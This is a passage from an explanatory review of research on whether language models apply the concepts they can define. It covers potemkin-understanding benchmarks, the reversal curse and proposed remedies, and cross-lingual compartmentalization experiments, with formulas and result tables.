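incoherence = 2 × (number of conflicting verdicts) / (number of examples)

Suppose a model has to write five haiku and five poems that are not haiku, then judge which of the ten are haiku. If it uses a 5-8-5 pattern for both writing and judging, it writes five 5-8-5 poems, accepts all of them, and rejects the other five. No verdict conflicts with the intended label, so the score is 0 even though none of the five accepted poems is a real haiku. A model that writes by the 5-8-5 pattern but judges by the 5-7-5 pattern rejects all five of its haiku. If it also correctly rejects the non-haiku, five of its ten verdicts conflict and the score is 2 × 5/10 = 1.

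A model that judges at random also scores about 1, as does one that accepts everything. A high score therefore shows that a model's generation and judgment do not match, but not why. It also shows a limit of the formal framework, which describes a model by a single function f. No single f can describe a model that offers a poem as a haiku and later rejects the same poem.

The researchers ran this test on the seven models and two reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model wrote 320 texts, five examples and five non-examples of each concept. GPT-4o classified about 102 of its texts, or 32 percent, as examples when it had written them as non-examples, or the reverse. Doubling that rate gives the published score of 0.64.

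A third test extends the method to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. Whenever a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write and answer five related questions and produce a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then graded the answers, and the researchers counted every grade that differed from the expected one. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

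| Model | Incoherence score | Conflicting verdicts | MMLU-based score | Unexpected grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 10% | 0.82 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 31% | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 2% | 0.66 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 5% | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 7% | 0.38 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
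| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 7% | 0.82 | 41% |
| All models | 0.22 | 11% | 0.62 | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as wrong concepts. Their results support this best for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Claude's incoherence score in game theory was 1.04, which means it contradicted itself slightly more often than chance. The other seven models scored below 0.2 overall. Qwen2-VL did worst at using concepts but had an incoherence score of only 0.13. It may have had stable but wrong concepts, or its own examples may have been easier to judge than those in the benchmark.

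The researchers describe the MMLU-based score as a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood something either when it answered or when it graded. The count would also miss any of its own mistakes that the model approves. But a grade can be unexpected for other reasons, such as when a model told to plant a mistake fails to do so and then rightly approves the answer, which is still correct. The bound also applies only to the rate before doubling, 31 percent, because doubling a lower bound can push it above the true share of errors.

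The two automated tests rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 had the second-highest incoherence score and the lowest MMLU-based score, while Gemini had one of the lowest incoherence scores and the highest MMLU-based score. The MMLU-based test requires models to plant and spot subtle errors, which the incoherence test does not, so the two scores probably measure different things.

### Doubled scores and the missing human baseline

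Critics have objected that the doubling makes the rates look larger. Someone who reads GPT-4o's incoherence score of 0.64 as 64 percent will think that it contradicted itself twice as often as it did. The doubled scale is meant to show how close a model is to guessing. If guessing gives 50 percent errors, an error rate of 28 percent is more than halfway from perfect performance to guessing. But only some columns of the paper's tables use this scale. The generation and editing errors are plain percentages, so a reader who halves every number will understate them.

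A more serious objection is that people also define concepts better than they apply them. A student can memorize the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and still fail to find one in a table of payoffs. If this is common, a definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on their tasks, but they argue that the tasks are not too hard for someone who understands the concepts. They give examples of errors that such a person would not make, such as GPT-4o filling the blank in "___ man" with "Old" when the line needed five syllables. But they chose these examples to support their argument, so the examples cannot show how often people would fail the benchmark as a whole.

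Mancoridis and colleagues also considered whether a definition alone is too weak a test. They simulated stricter keystones that required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further classification questions correctly. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. Most concepts still failed, but the standard is demanding because a model that gets each question right 85 percent of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time.

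The benchmark shows that these models often misused concepts they could define. Because it has no human scores, it does not show that the gap is wider than in people, or that the models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do. The strongest evidence for that last claim comes from individual cases, such as the rhyme, where a model defines the concept correctly, misapplies it and recognizes the error when asked.

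### Errors of execution

A model can have the right concept and still fail at a task that uses it. Someone who knows the haiku pattern may miscount syllables while writing, then count correctly when checking the poem. The incoherence test would record a conflict even though their concept of a haiku never changed. Language models are especially prone to miscounting syllables because they process text as tokens, which do not correspond to syllables or sounds.

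Only four of the 32 concepts depend directly on sound: the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, the slant rhyme and the anapest, a metrical foot of two unstressed syllables and a stressed one. But a model could understand a concept and still fail the generation task, which added other difficulties. In game theory, for example, a model might have to construct a table of payoffs that used no number twice and had exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse.

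Some prompts asked for a symmetric game in which all the numbers in both players' payoffs were different. Taken literally, this is impossible, because players in a symmetric game receive the same payoffs when they swap roles, so every number has to appear at least twice. This problem affects at most one concept in nine, but it is a reason to be cautious about the very high failure rates in that part of the benchmark.

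Difficulty with execution explains the classification errors less easily, because classification requires only a yes or no answer. It also does not explain why GPT-4o identified an uncle and a nephew in a family of a mother, her three adult children and one son's wife. GPT-4o had correctly defined an uncle as the brother of a nephew's parent, but the description included no nephew.

The line between a flawed concept and flawed execution may be unclear in a language model. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can support or override one another. They argue that people who can explain something can usually apply it, but that in language models the two abilities may depend on different mechanisms, which supports the warning about exams. They also point out that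 a model may answer poorly because other signals have overridden a sound procedure. The taxi model described above is one example, since it identified the shared intersection correctly even for pairs of routes where it behaved inconsistently.

The behavioral evidence therefore doesn't establish Mancoridis and colleagues' conclusion that models "contain conflicting representations of the same idea". GPT-4o may have stored a single, correct representation of the ABAB scheme that was outweighed by a tendency to choose words that suit the line.

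### Reasoning models and newer systems

All nine models in the study are now old, and the three reasoning models among them give mixed evidence of what has changed since. Their incoherence scores were 0.16, 0.03 and 0.04, well below those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, though Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09 without being a reasoning model. Greater consistency did not bring greater accuracy, since R1 was no better than V3 at generating examples and made more editing errors, 52 percent against 36 percent.

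There appears to be no published replication of the benchmark on models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on imaginary worlds with different physical laws. A model that failed typically named the imaginary law correctly, in this case that a quantity decays exponentially over time, but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Newer models can therefore still state a rule correctly and fail to apply it. But the study ran only five trials per model, and its invented laws contradict the real physics that models have learned, whereas the definition of a haiku involves no such conflict. The failures are thus weak evidence of how often newer models misapply familiar concepts.

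### No comparison of training objectives

The study does not show that next-token prediction causes incoherence. Every model in it was first trained that way, so there is no comparison group with different initial training. The models also differ in size, data and later training, any of which could explain the differences in their scores.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come closest to a controlled comparison, because both start from the same pretrained base. R1 had much more reinforcement learning, which was also pointwise. Its incoherence score was 0.04, against 0.13 for V3, or about 6 conflicts in 320 instead of 21. So a model trained pointwise can show very little incoherence on this test. But R1 also reasons at length before it answers, so it may simply have corrected more of its mistakes.

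*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) makes the missing comparison between training objectives, but on a much smaller scale. It trains networks on artificial worlds in which actions lead from one state to another, using either a next-state objective or a compositional one. When a network wrongly predicted the result of an action held out of training, it often gave the result of a different action from the same state. These mix-ups made up 64 percent of the errors under the next-state objective and 36 percent under the compositional one. Linking potemkins to next-token prediction would require a similar experiment on language models that differ only in their training objective.

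## Facts learned in one direction but not in reverse

Potemkins are hard to interpret because researchers do not know exactly what a model learned about haiku or rhyme. Teaching a model invented facts avoids this problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model could often supply the description when given her name, but not her name when given the description. This failure to supply A when given B, after learning "A is B", is called the reversal curse.

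The training data had 30 facts always stated with the name first and 30 always stated with the description first, each in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such statements are reversible. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
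|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Strict grading partly explains the 50 percent, since a model is less likely to reproduce a description word for word than a name. It does not explain the zeros, because the model, when given a description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models and more data did not help.

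Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know in which order GPT-4's training data stated these facts. Some of the failures may also have occurred because OpenAI trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, though Meta's Llama models showed the same pattern without such training.

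A model with the reversal curse falls short of concept coherence, even if it doesn't necessarily contradict itself, because it cannot draw a simple inference from a fact it can reproduce.

### The gap in newer models

The gap between the two directions has narrowed but not closed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first checking whether a model could complete each fact in its original context, then asking about it in both directions. Among the facts GPT-5 could complete, it recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 percent when the question reversed it. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap fell from nine percentage points to two.

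These figures do not show that GPT-5 learned to reverse facts. Its training data probably stated many of them in both orders, and it may have learned each order separately.

On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it. However, a model can answer a multiple-choice question without a reverse association. One of their questions is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the options include Oasis, a model can go from "Oasis" to "Boardwalk", which is the direction it learned.

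### Facts in the prompt

The reversal curse concerns facts stored in a model's weights. Models can usually work out the reverse of "A is B" if the statement is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two cases by either fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the dataset of fictitious celebrities or putting the whole dataset in its prompt. They then checked which of four names the model gave the highest probability for each description.

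When the facts were in the prompt, the model almost always answered correctly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model favored names that had followed descriptions in training, and none of the correct names had done so.

To improve generalization from fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the training statements while those statements were in its prompt, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy rose to about the level achieved with the facts in the prompt.

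Fine-tuning alone could also produce some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. In a dataset about 110 categories with made-up names, the fine-tuned model did better than chance. Related facts may have helped it infer the answer, whereas isolated facts about invented celebrities provide no such help. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get "eagles are a type of bird" right partly because it also learned that eagles have wings.

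Even a model that understands how two relations correspond can fail to recall a fact when the names are in reverse order. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented families. After seeing "A is the father of B", the best models answered "Who is the son of A?" with B more than 95 percent of the time. This requires knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father", but A still comes before B. When the question gave B and asked for A, accuracy was far lower. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to learn.

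### One vector for each entity

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) asked whether the transformer, the standard design for language models, can learn reversal at all. They began with an abstract version of the task that replaced names with embeddings, which are vectors learned during training. Each entity, such as a person, had its own embedding, and so did each relation. A fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, and the model had to predict the object from the other two.

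The data had six pairs of inverse relations, such as "wife" and "husband", and two groups of entities. Training included both directions of every fact about the first group, so the model could learn the rule linking them. It included only one direction of each fact about the second group, and the test covered the missing directions.

Wang and Sun score the results by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each question, the model ranks all the possible answers, and the score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct one:

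MRR = (1/Q) × Σ (1/rank of the correct answer)

Here Q is the number of questions. If the correct answers to three questions rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Correct answers ranked below first still add to the score, so the MRR is at least as high as the share of questions where the model's first choice is right. An MRR of 0.81 means the first choice was right for between 62 and 81 percent of questions.

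Standard transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on their depth and the number of entities. Wang and Sun report the best test score from any point in training, which slightly inflates the results, but the models had clearly learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction.

The researchers then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, and trained models to predict the names. Accuracy fell to 0.0 percent at every depth they tried. With the same number of entities but no names, the MRR had been about 0.95.

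### Inconsistent and entangled representations

Wang and Sun attribute this failure to the binding problem, the long-standing question in neuroscience and AI of how a network combines scattered information into unified concepts. They propose two causes.

The first problem is that a model can represent the same person inconsistently. When it reads "Mary Stone's husband is", its lower layers combine the tokens of her name into a representation of her. When it completes "Tom Smith's wife is", its upper layers form a representation of her as a prediction. Nothing in the standard design makes these two representations match, so training on the fact about Tom's wife can link Tom to the upper-layer representation without linking anything to the lower-layer one. This mismatch can't arise in the abstract version, where Mary has a single embedding.

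The second cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another. Suppose that a layer produces the representations a and b of two people. The layer has a set of internal units, and each unit i has an output vector vᵢ. If αᵢ and βᵢ are the activations of unit i for the two people, then

a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

Training changes the vectors vᵢ to reduce the loss L. Because both people use these vectors, the gradient for each one combines what would help a with what would help b:

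∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ(∂L/∂a) + βᵢ(∂L/∂b)

Gradient descent subtracts η times this gradient from each vᵢ, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying each change by αᵢ and adding them up gives the change in a:

Δa = −η|α|²(∂L/∂a) − η(α · β)(∂L/∂b)

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces its own loss. The second moves a in the direction that would reduce b's loss, by an amount that depends on how much the activations overlap. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then |α|² is 2 and α · β is 1. If the two gradients are equally large, a moves half as far in b's direction as in its own. If no unit is active for both people, α · β is 0 and there is no interference.

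The derivation treats the activations as fixed and omits some parts of a real layer, but it shows why similar names could cause errors. Two people called Tom are likely to activate some of the same units, even if they have nothing else in common. Sharing parameters can help a model when two questions concern the same fact, but here it mixes up facts that should stay separate.

### Predicting a representation instead of a name

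To make the representations consistent, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts the representation of something instead of the thing itself. Researchers have used it mostly for images and video.

Wang and Sun's version has a recognition module, which turns each name into a vector, and a semantic module, which takes the vectors for a subject and a relation and predicts the vector for the object. In training, the target is the vector that the recognition module produces for the object's name. So when the model learns that Tom's wife is Mary Stone, it learns to predict the same vector that it uses for Mary Stone when she is the subject.

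The loss is contrastive. It compares the predicted vector p with the correct target e⁺ and with the vectors eⱼ of the other concepts in the same training batch:

loss = −ln [exp(s(p, e⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(s(p, eⱼ))]

The function s measures similarity, and the sum includes the correct target. The other concepts in the sum keep the model from giving every entity the same vector, as in Howe and Wingate's loss for aligning copies of the same text.

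The models could now reverse facts, but deeper models were worse at it. The table gives the average MRR over three training runs for names whose tokens were each shared by ten entities.

| Recognition layers | As many semantic layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.594 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.565 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.371 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun argue that interference accumulates from layer to layer. Their abstract experiments, which used no names, support this, because an 18-layer model did about as well as a one-layer model. Scores fell when names overlapped more, and when 20 entities shared each token, some of the deeper models scored close to zero.

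Widening the network, which should reduce the overlap, helped only slightly. Memory layers worked much better. A memory layer has very many units but activates only a few at a time, so each name can have a nearly separate set. This comes close to recreating the abstract task, in which each entity had its own embedding. A wider recognition module with almost as many parameters did much worse, so the improvement did not come from extra capacity. However, memory layers failed in standard transformers trained to predict names, so separating the entities was not enough without consistent representations.

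To use this remedy, the designer has to mark where each concept is, because ordinary text doesn't show which vectors the model should predict. This is easy when every fact has a subject, a relation and an object, but not when a concept is spread over a paragraph. The memory layers also rely on each name referring to a different entity. If one person had two names, the layers would make learning harder, because the model would store the two names separately.

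Wang and Sun also show that reversal is useful in arithmetic puzzles. If a model learns that X is 5, that Y is 3 and that X plus Y equals Z, it has to get from the sum back to Z before it can store Z's value. Their model did better on large puzzles, with up to about 6,500 facts, than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. However, the comparison used only 20 puzzles of each size, and they had trained their model specifically for such puzzles.

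### Changing the training data

A more direct remedy is to show the model each fact in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on a reversed copy of it. They compared several ways of reversing the text. One reverses the order of all the words, turning "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another keeps names intact, so her whole name moves to the start of the sentence.

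The experiments tested these methods on artificial entities with names of different lengths. Half of the facts appeared in both directions in the training data. The rest appeared in only one direction, and the models were tested on the other.

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original and every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
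| Original and reversed with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the models trained on fully reversed text had difficulty linking a name to its reversed form. If so, training on both orders is not enough when the model doesn't link the two forms to the same entity.

The gains were much smaller on real facts. A standard model with 1.4 billion parameters could identify 0.9 percent of celebrities from a parent's name. Adding reversed text to pretraining raised this to 3.6 percent with the same amount of computation.

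Training on natural sentences in both orders also works. When Zhu and colleagues included statements such as "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef" in their training data, the gap between the two directions almost disappeared. But someone has to write or generate the second version, and the model may still not form a single concept of the fact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested that last point with two methods that hide words during training. The first, BERT's method, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The second kept next-token prediction but preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, and the model had to predict those words when it reached them in the complete sentence. On the fictitious celebrities, the first method reached 86.4 percent accuracy in reverse and the second 45.0 percent,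 while ordinary next-token training stayed near zero. The two methods used different models, which may explain some or all of the gap between them.

Both methods failed completely when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. To answer the reverse question about a fact learned as "A is B", the model had to practice predicting A.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for the two directions of each fact. If a model stored a fact once and used it in both directions, these states should be more alike than its states for unrelated facts, but they found little sign of this. They also subtracted the vector for each reversed fact from the vector for the original and trained a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between separate facts. The probe could not distinguish a reversal from another fact about the same subject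 with BERT's method, or from an unrelated fact with the other method.

The models seem to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction. The probe could have missed a nonlinear connection between the two copies, but the result supports Wang and Sun's objection that such methods sidestep the underlying problem. Wang and Sun evaluated their own models' answers but did not run a comparable test on the internal states.

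### The loss, the architecture and the input format

The pointwise objective alone does not cause the failure. Wang and Sun's models learned to reverse facts in an abstract task with ordinary cross-entropy. BERT's loss, which is also pointwise, worked too. The JEPA's contrastive loss compares a prediction with several concepts, but it doesn't compare the model's answers to different questions, as a consistency function would.

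One specific weakness of next-token prediction is that training on "A is B" adds −ln p(B | A) to the loss but no term for p(A | B). Hiding A or reversing the sentence adds a term for predicting A from B, which explains why both methods help. The missing term makes reversal harder but not impossible. Wang and Sun's abstract models were never trained on the reversed test facts, but inferred them from the rule learned on other entities.

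The architecture determines whether learning in one direction carries over to the other. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when B is to its right. A reversed question puts B on the left, so the loss alone doesn't explain why this training helps the model answer it.

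In a simplified one-layer model, Jeon and colleagues found that B's contribution to the prediction of A is the product of two numbers. The first measures how strongly B suggests A, wherever B appears, and the second measures the model's attention to B's position. Training in one order increases the first number, which the model can then use in the other order. Diffusion models still show some reversal failures, which *DiffER* (2026) attributes partly to hiding only some of the tokens in a name.

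Wang and Sun's experiments suggest that reversal fails mainly because of the format of the inputs and outputs, since the model succeeded with single embeddings but failed completely when two-token names replaced them. Their JEPA changed both the loss and what the model predicts, so its success doesn't show which change mattered more.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show that neither change is strictly necessary. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, using ordinary next-token prediction. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, the data stated that Alice's husband is Bob. It also included two statements that add no information: that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that Bob's name is Bob. The model then correctly named the wife of a given husband about half the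 time, but almost never did so when trained on the forward facts alone.

The model never learned the reversal when the data said "the name of Alice is Alice" instead of mentioning the wife of Alice's husband. It often gave Bob as the name of Bob's wife, apparently because it had learned to copy the name in the question. Accuracy also fell with name length, from nearly 100 percent when each name was a single token to about 50 percent with two tokens and 10 percent with three. This fits Wang and Sun's view that much of the difficulty lies in assembling one entity from several tokens.

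## The same text in several codes

A model that stores a fact once for each direction keeps two copies of the same information. Howe and Wingate looked for such duplication on a much larger scale by training models on the same kind of text in several artificial codes. They call the failure compartmentalization. A compartmentalized model learns the same content separately for each presentation, with little or no sharing. A presentation is a form the content takes, such as a language, a format or a question.

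Howe and Wingate's codes differ only in the numbers that stand for the tokens. Real languages make a poor first test because they differ in grammar and subject matter as well as vocabulary, so there may be good reason for a model to treat them differently.

### Copying the vocabulary

A language model receives each token as a number, which it uses to look up a vector. Howe and Wingate started with a vocabulary of V = 16,384 tokens and copied it c times, giving each copy its own range of numbers. Token t in code j gets the number

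t + j × V

where j runs from 0 to c − 1. Token 500 is therefore 500 in the first code, 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. A sentence has the same words in the same order in every code, but no two codes have a number in common. Each number starts with its own random vector, so nothing in the model initially links 500 to 16,884. The only clue that they are the same word is that they play the same role in their respective codes.

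With c = 1, this is ordinary training. With c = 8, the model trains on the same total amount of text, but only an eighth of it is in each code. The extra codes add parameters for the token vectors, while the rest of the network stays the same size. The model in most of the experiments grows from 14.7 million parameters with one code to 73.4 million with eight. Howe and Wingate also gave each code a learned vector that marks its tokens, so the model doesn't have to infer which code it is reading.

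### The cost of each extra code

The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 1.2 million to about 1 billion parameters with one code. As the number of codes grew, models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. The paper measures the first effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = (steps taken with c codes) / (steps that the one-code model needed for the same loss)

If a model with several codes takes 1,000,000 steps to reach the loss that the one-code model reached after 200,000, the slowdown is 5.0×.

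If a model learned each code separately and the codes didn't compete for capacity, the slowdown would be about c, because each code makes up only 1/c of the text. With eight codes, a slowdown of 5.0× would therefore suggest that the model shares some of what it learns across codes. With four, it would suggest that the codes compete for capacity. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that a small gap in loss corresponds to many steps, which can also make the slowdown look large.

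The final loss is easier to interpret. With one code, the 14.7-million-parameter model ended at 3.932 nats. Two codes added 0.154 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens by 14 percent, and four added 0.310, which lowers it by 27 percent. These gaps are more likely to come from a lack of capacity than a lack of text. A model that learns each code separately has to fit several copies of English into the same network. Text wasn't scarce, because the model trained on about 131 billion tokens. Even with four codes, each code supplied more than 30 billion, far more than such a small model needs.

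### A shared solution that training misses

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that a network of this kind can handle several codes as well as it handles one.

In one experiment, they copied the first code's token vectors to all the other codes before training. Every version of a word therefore started with the same vector, but training could change each one separately. With both two and eight codes, these models stayed close to the one-code loss throughout training. The two-code result held at four model sizes.

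In the other, they trained a model on one code for a million steps and only then duplicated its token vectors to create two, four or eight codes. The copies of a token start with identical vectors, so the model at first divides the token's probability equally among them. With eight codes, this alone adds ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, to the loss. The models recovered within about 2,000 further steps and then matched the one-code model. The extra training lasted 20,000 steps, or 2 percent of the original run.

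One network can therefore handle eight codes almost as well as it handles one. This shared solution has a lower next-token loss than the solutions models reach from a random start, so the pointwise objective favors sharing here. But gradient descent does not find the shared solution in a million steps. Sharing lowers the loss only indirectly, by improving predictions within each code.

### Paired passages

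One remedy is to show the model which texts match. Howe and Wingate added "translations" to the training data, each a passage in one code followed by the same passage in another. Models learned this task easily, and their loss on the second half of each pair fell to nearly zero. But their loss on ordinary passages improved only when there were many codes and many pairs.

A model can translate between codes by looking back at the first half of the pair and converting each token with a lookup table, so it doesn't have to use the same knowledge of English for both codes.

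With eight codes, paired data reduced compartmentalization when it made up at least half of the training data. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, strengthened the effect. With six codes, the improvement appeared only when 75 percent of the data was paired and weight decay was fairly strong. With five, weight decay made no difference, however much of the data was paired. Separate copies may become harder to maintain as the number of codes and the weight decay increase, but Howe and Wingate did not establish the cause.

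### Pulling matching passages together

The contrastive loss described earlier acts directly on the representations, in this case each passage's average vector halfway through the network. Howe and Wingate tested it on the 14.7-million-parameter model. With eight codes, it closed about 84 percent of the gap to the one-code loss. With four, it reduced the gap from 0.310 to 0.228 nats:

(0.310 − 0.228) / 0.310 ≈ 26 percent

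With two codes, the loss closed none of the gap. That failure depends partly on how many passages the loss compares. Increasing the number of candidate passages from 32 to 512 reduced the gap with two codes by about 43 percent, from 0.154 to 0.088 nats, but no setting closed it completely.

An auxiliary loss that compares presentations can therefore help a model find the solution that next-token training misses. But it helps least with two codes, the case closest to a fact that appears in just two languages or formats. Most of these results also come from a single training run per setting, and the researchers tried the contrastive loss at only one model size.

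### Uneven splits and longer texts

The codes have identical grammar and content, which makes the test easier. But it is also unusually hard because disjoint codes share no tokens, while natural languages share names, numerals, punctuation and related words that can help a model connect them. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, or about 50 English words, which leaves little context for working out a token's role.

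The even split between codes matters too. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) had already trained models on copied vocabularies, varying how much text each code received. The table compares these models with separate models trained on the same amount of text in one code. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

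| Codes and their shares of the text | Perplexity | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Two codes, 50% each | 26.1 | 25.3 |
| Two codes, 90% and 10% (result for the rarer one) | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Ten codes, 10% each | about 35.5 | 48.4 |

When the data was split evenly between two codes, one model trained on both did slightly worse than two separate models. But joint training greatly improved results on a rare code paired with a dominant one, and it also helped with ten equally common codes. The vectors of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.28 with a 90/10 split, against 0.02 with an even split. Howe and Wingate's results for two codes may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to data in which one presentation dominates, as English does on much of the web.

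The benefit was smaller for real languages. When French made up 10 percent of the text and English the rest, the perplexity for French was 31.9 with separate vocabularies, only a little better than the 34.1 of a French-only model. It fell to 29.0 when Schäfer and colleagues merged the tokens the two languages shared, so natural cues help. They found no sign that the uneven split made the representations of English and French more alike.

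Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used passages of up to 2,048 tokens and models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They also measured something closer to concept coherence than the average loss. They scattered 2,048 invented facts through the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each fact appeared in each language. Their score is

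100 × (accuracy gained per mention in the other language) / (accuracy gained per mention in the language of the question)

If each English mention of a fact raises accuracy on English questions by 0.05 percentage points, and each Arabic mention raises it by 0.005, the score is 10 percent. The published figures average the two directions. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Training | Score |
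|---|---|
| Two copies of English, separate vectors | −2.6% |
| Two copies, 20% of each vector shared | 8.6% |
| Two copies, 50% of each vector shared | 82.7% |
| Two copies, identical initial vectors | 78.6% |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic, some words swapped between languages | 2.2% |
| English and Arabic, alignment loss | 2.5% |
| English and Arabic, Arabic words replaced by English ones | 12.6% |

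Scores slightly below zero reflect noise, so the two copies of English shared essentially no facts. The larger model did no better, at −1.5 percent. Short passages and small models therefore do not fully explain Howe and Wingate's findings.

Starting with identical vectors worked well but not perfectly, because the two copies drifted apart during training. This drift could easily go unnoticed in Howe and Wingate's loss curves, since a fact that appears a few hundred times in billions of tokens barely affects the average loss.

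The alignment losses that Gaber and colleagues tried on English and Arabic, including a contrastive one, had little effect, which fits Howe and Wingate's weak results for two codes. Their most effective remedy was to use a dictionary to replace each Arabic word in the data with an English one, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. With a shuffled dictionary the score was only 3.0 percent, so the languages have to share meanings as well as tokens. With a correct dictionary, the method also raised the score for English and Russian from 1.9 to 23.3 percent. Most of the gap remained for both language pairs, so vocabulary is only part of the problem.

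### Similar representations in real languages

In a small experiment with real languages, Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 million to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, using either one vocabulary for both languages or two separate ones. The two versions had similar losses, and both predicted English worse than an English-only model after the same number of steps. They conclude that, early in training, small models learn the two languages almost separately. The evidence is suggestive at best, because English and Chinese share few tokens, so separating their vocabularies changes little, and the larger models had too little training to support conclusions about scale. The paper also compares two formats in one language, biographies and questions, which competed more for capacity.

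Other researchers have found that models do represent different languages similarly. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the text. All four, including the one that saw no pairs, developed closely related representations of the two languages in their middle layers. Adding pairs made almost no difference by the end of training. Howe and Wingate also found that a modest amount of paired text achieves little, but here the model without pairs was already well aligned.

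Paired text may be more useful for teaching models to use context in another language. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports that placing whole documents next to their translations makes models better at this. A model can learn to use a prompt this way without sharing facts between languages in its parameters.

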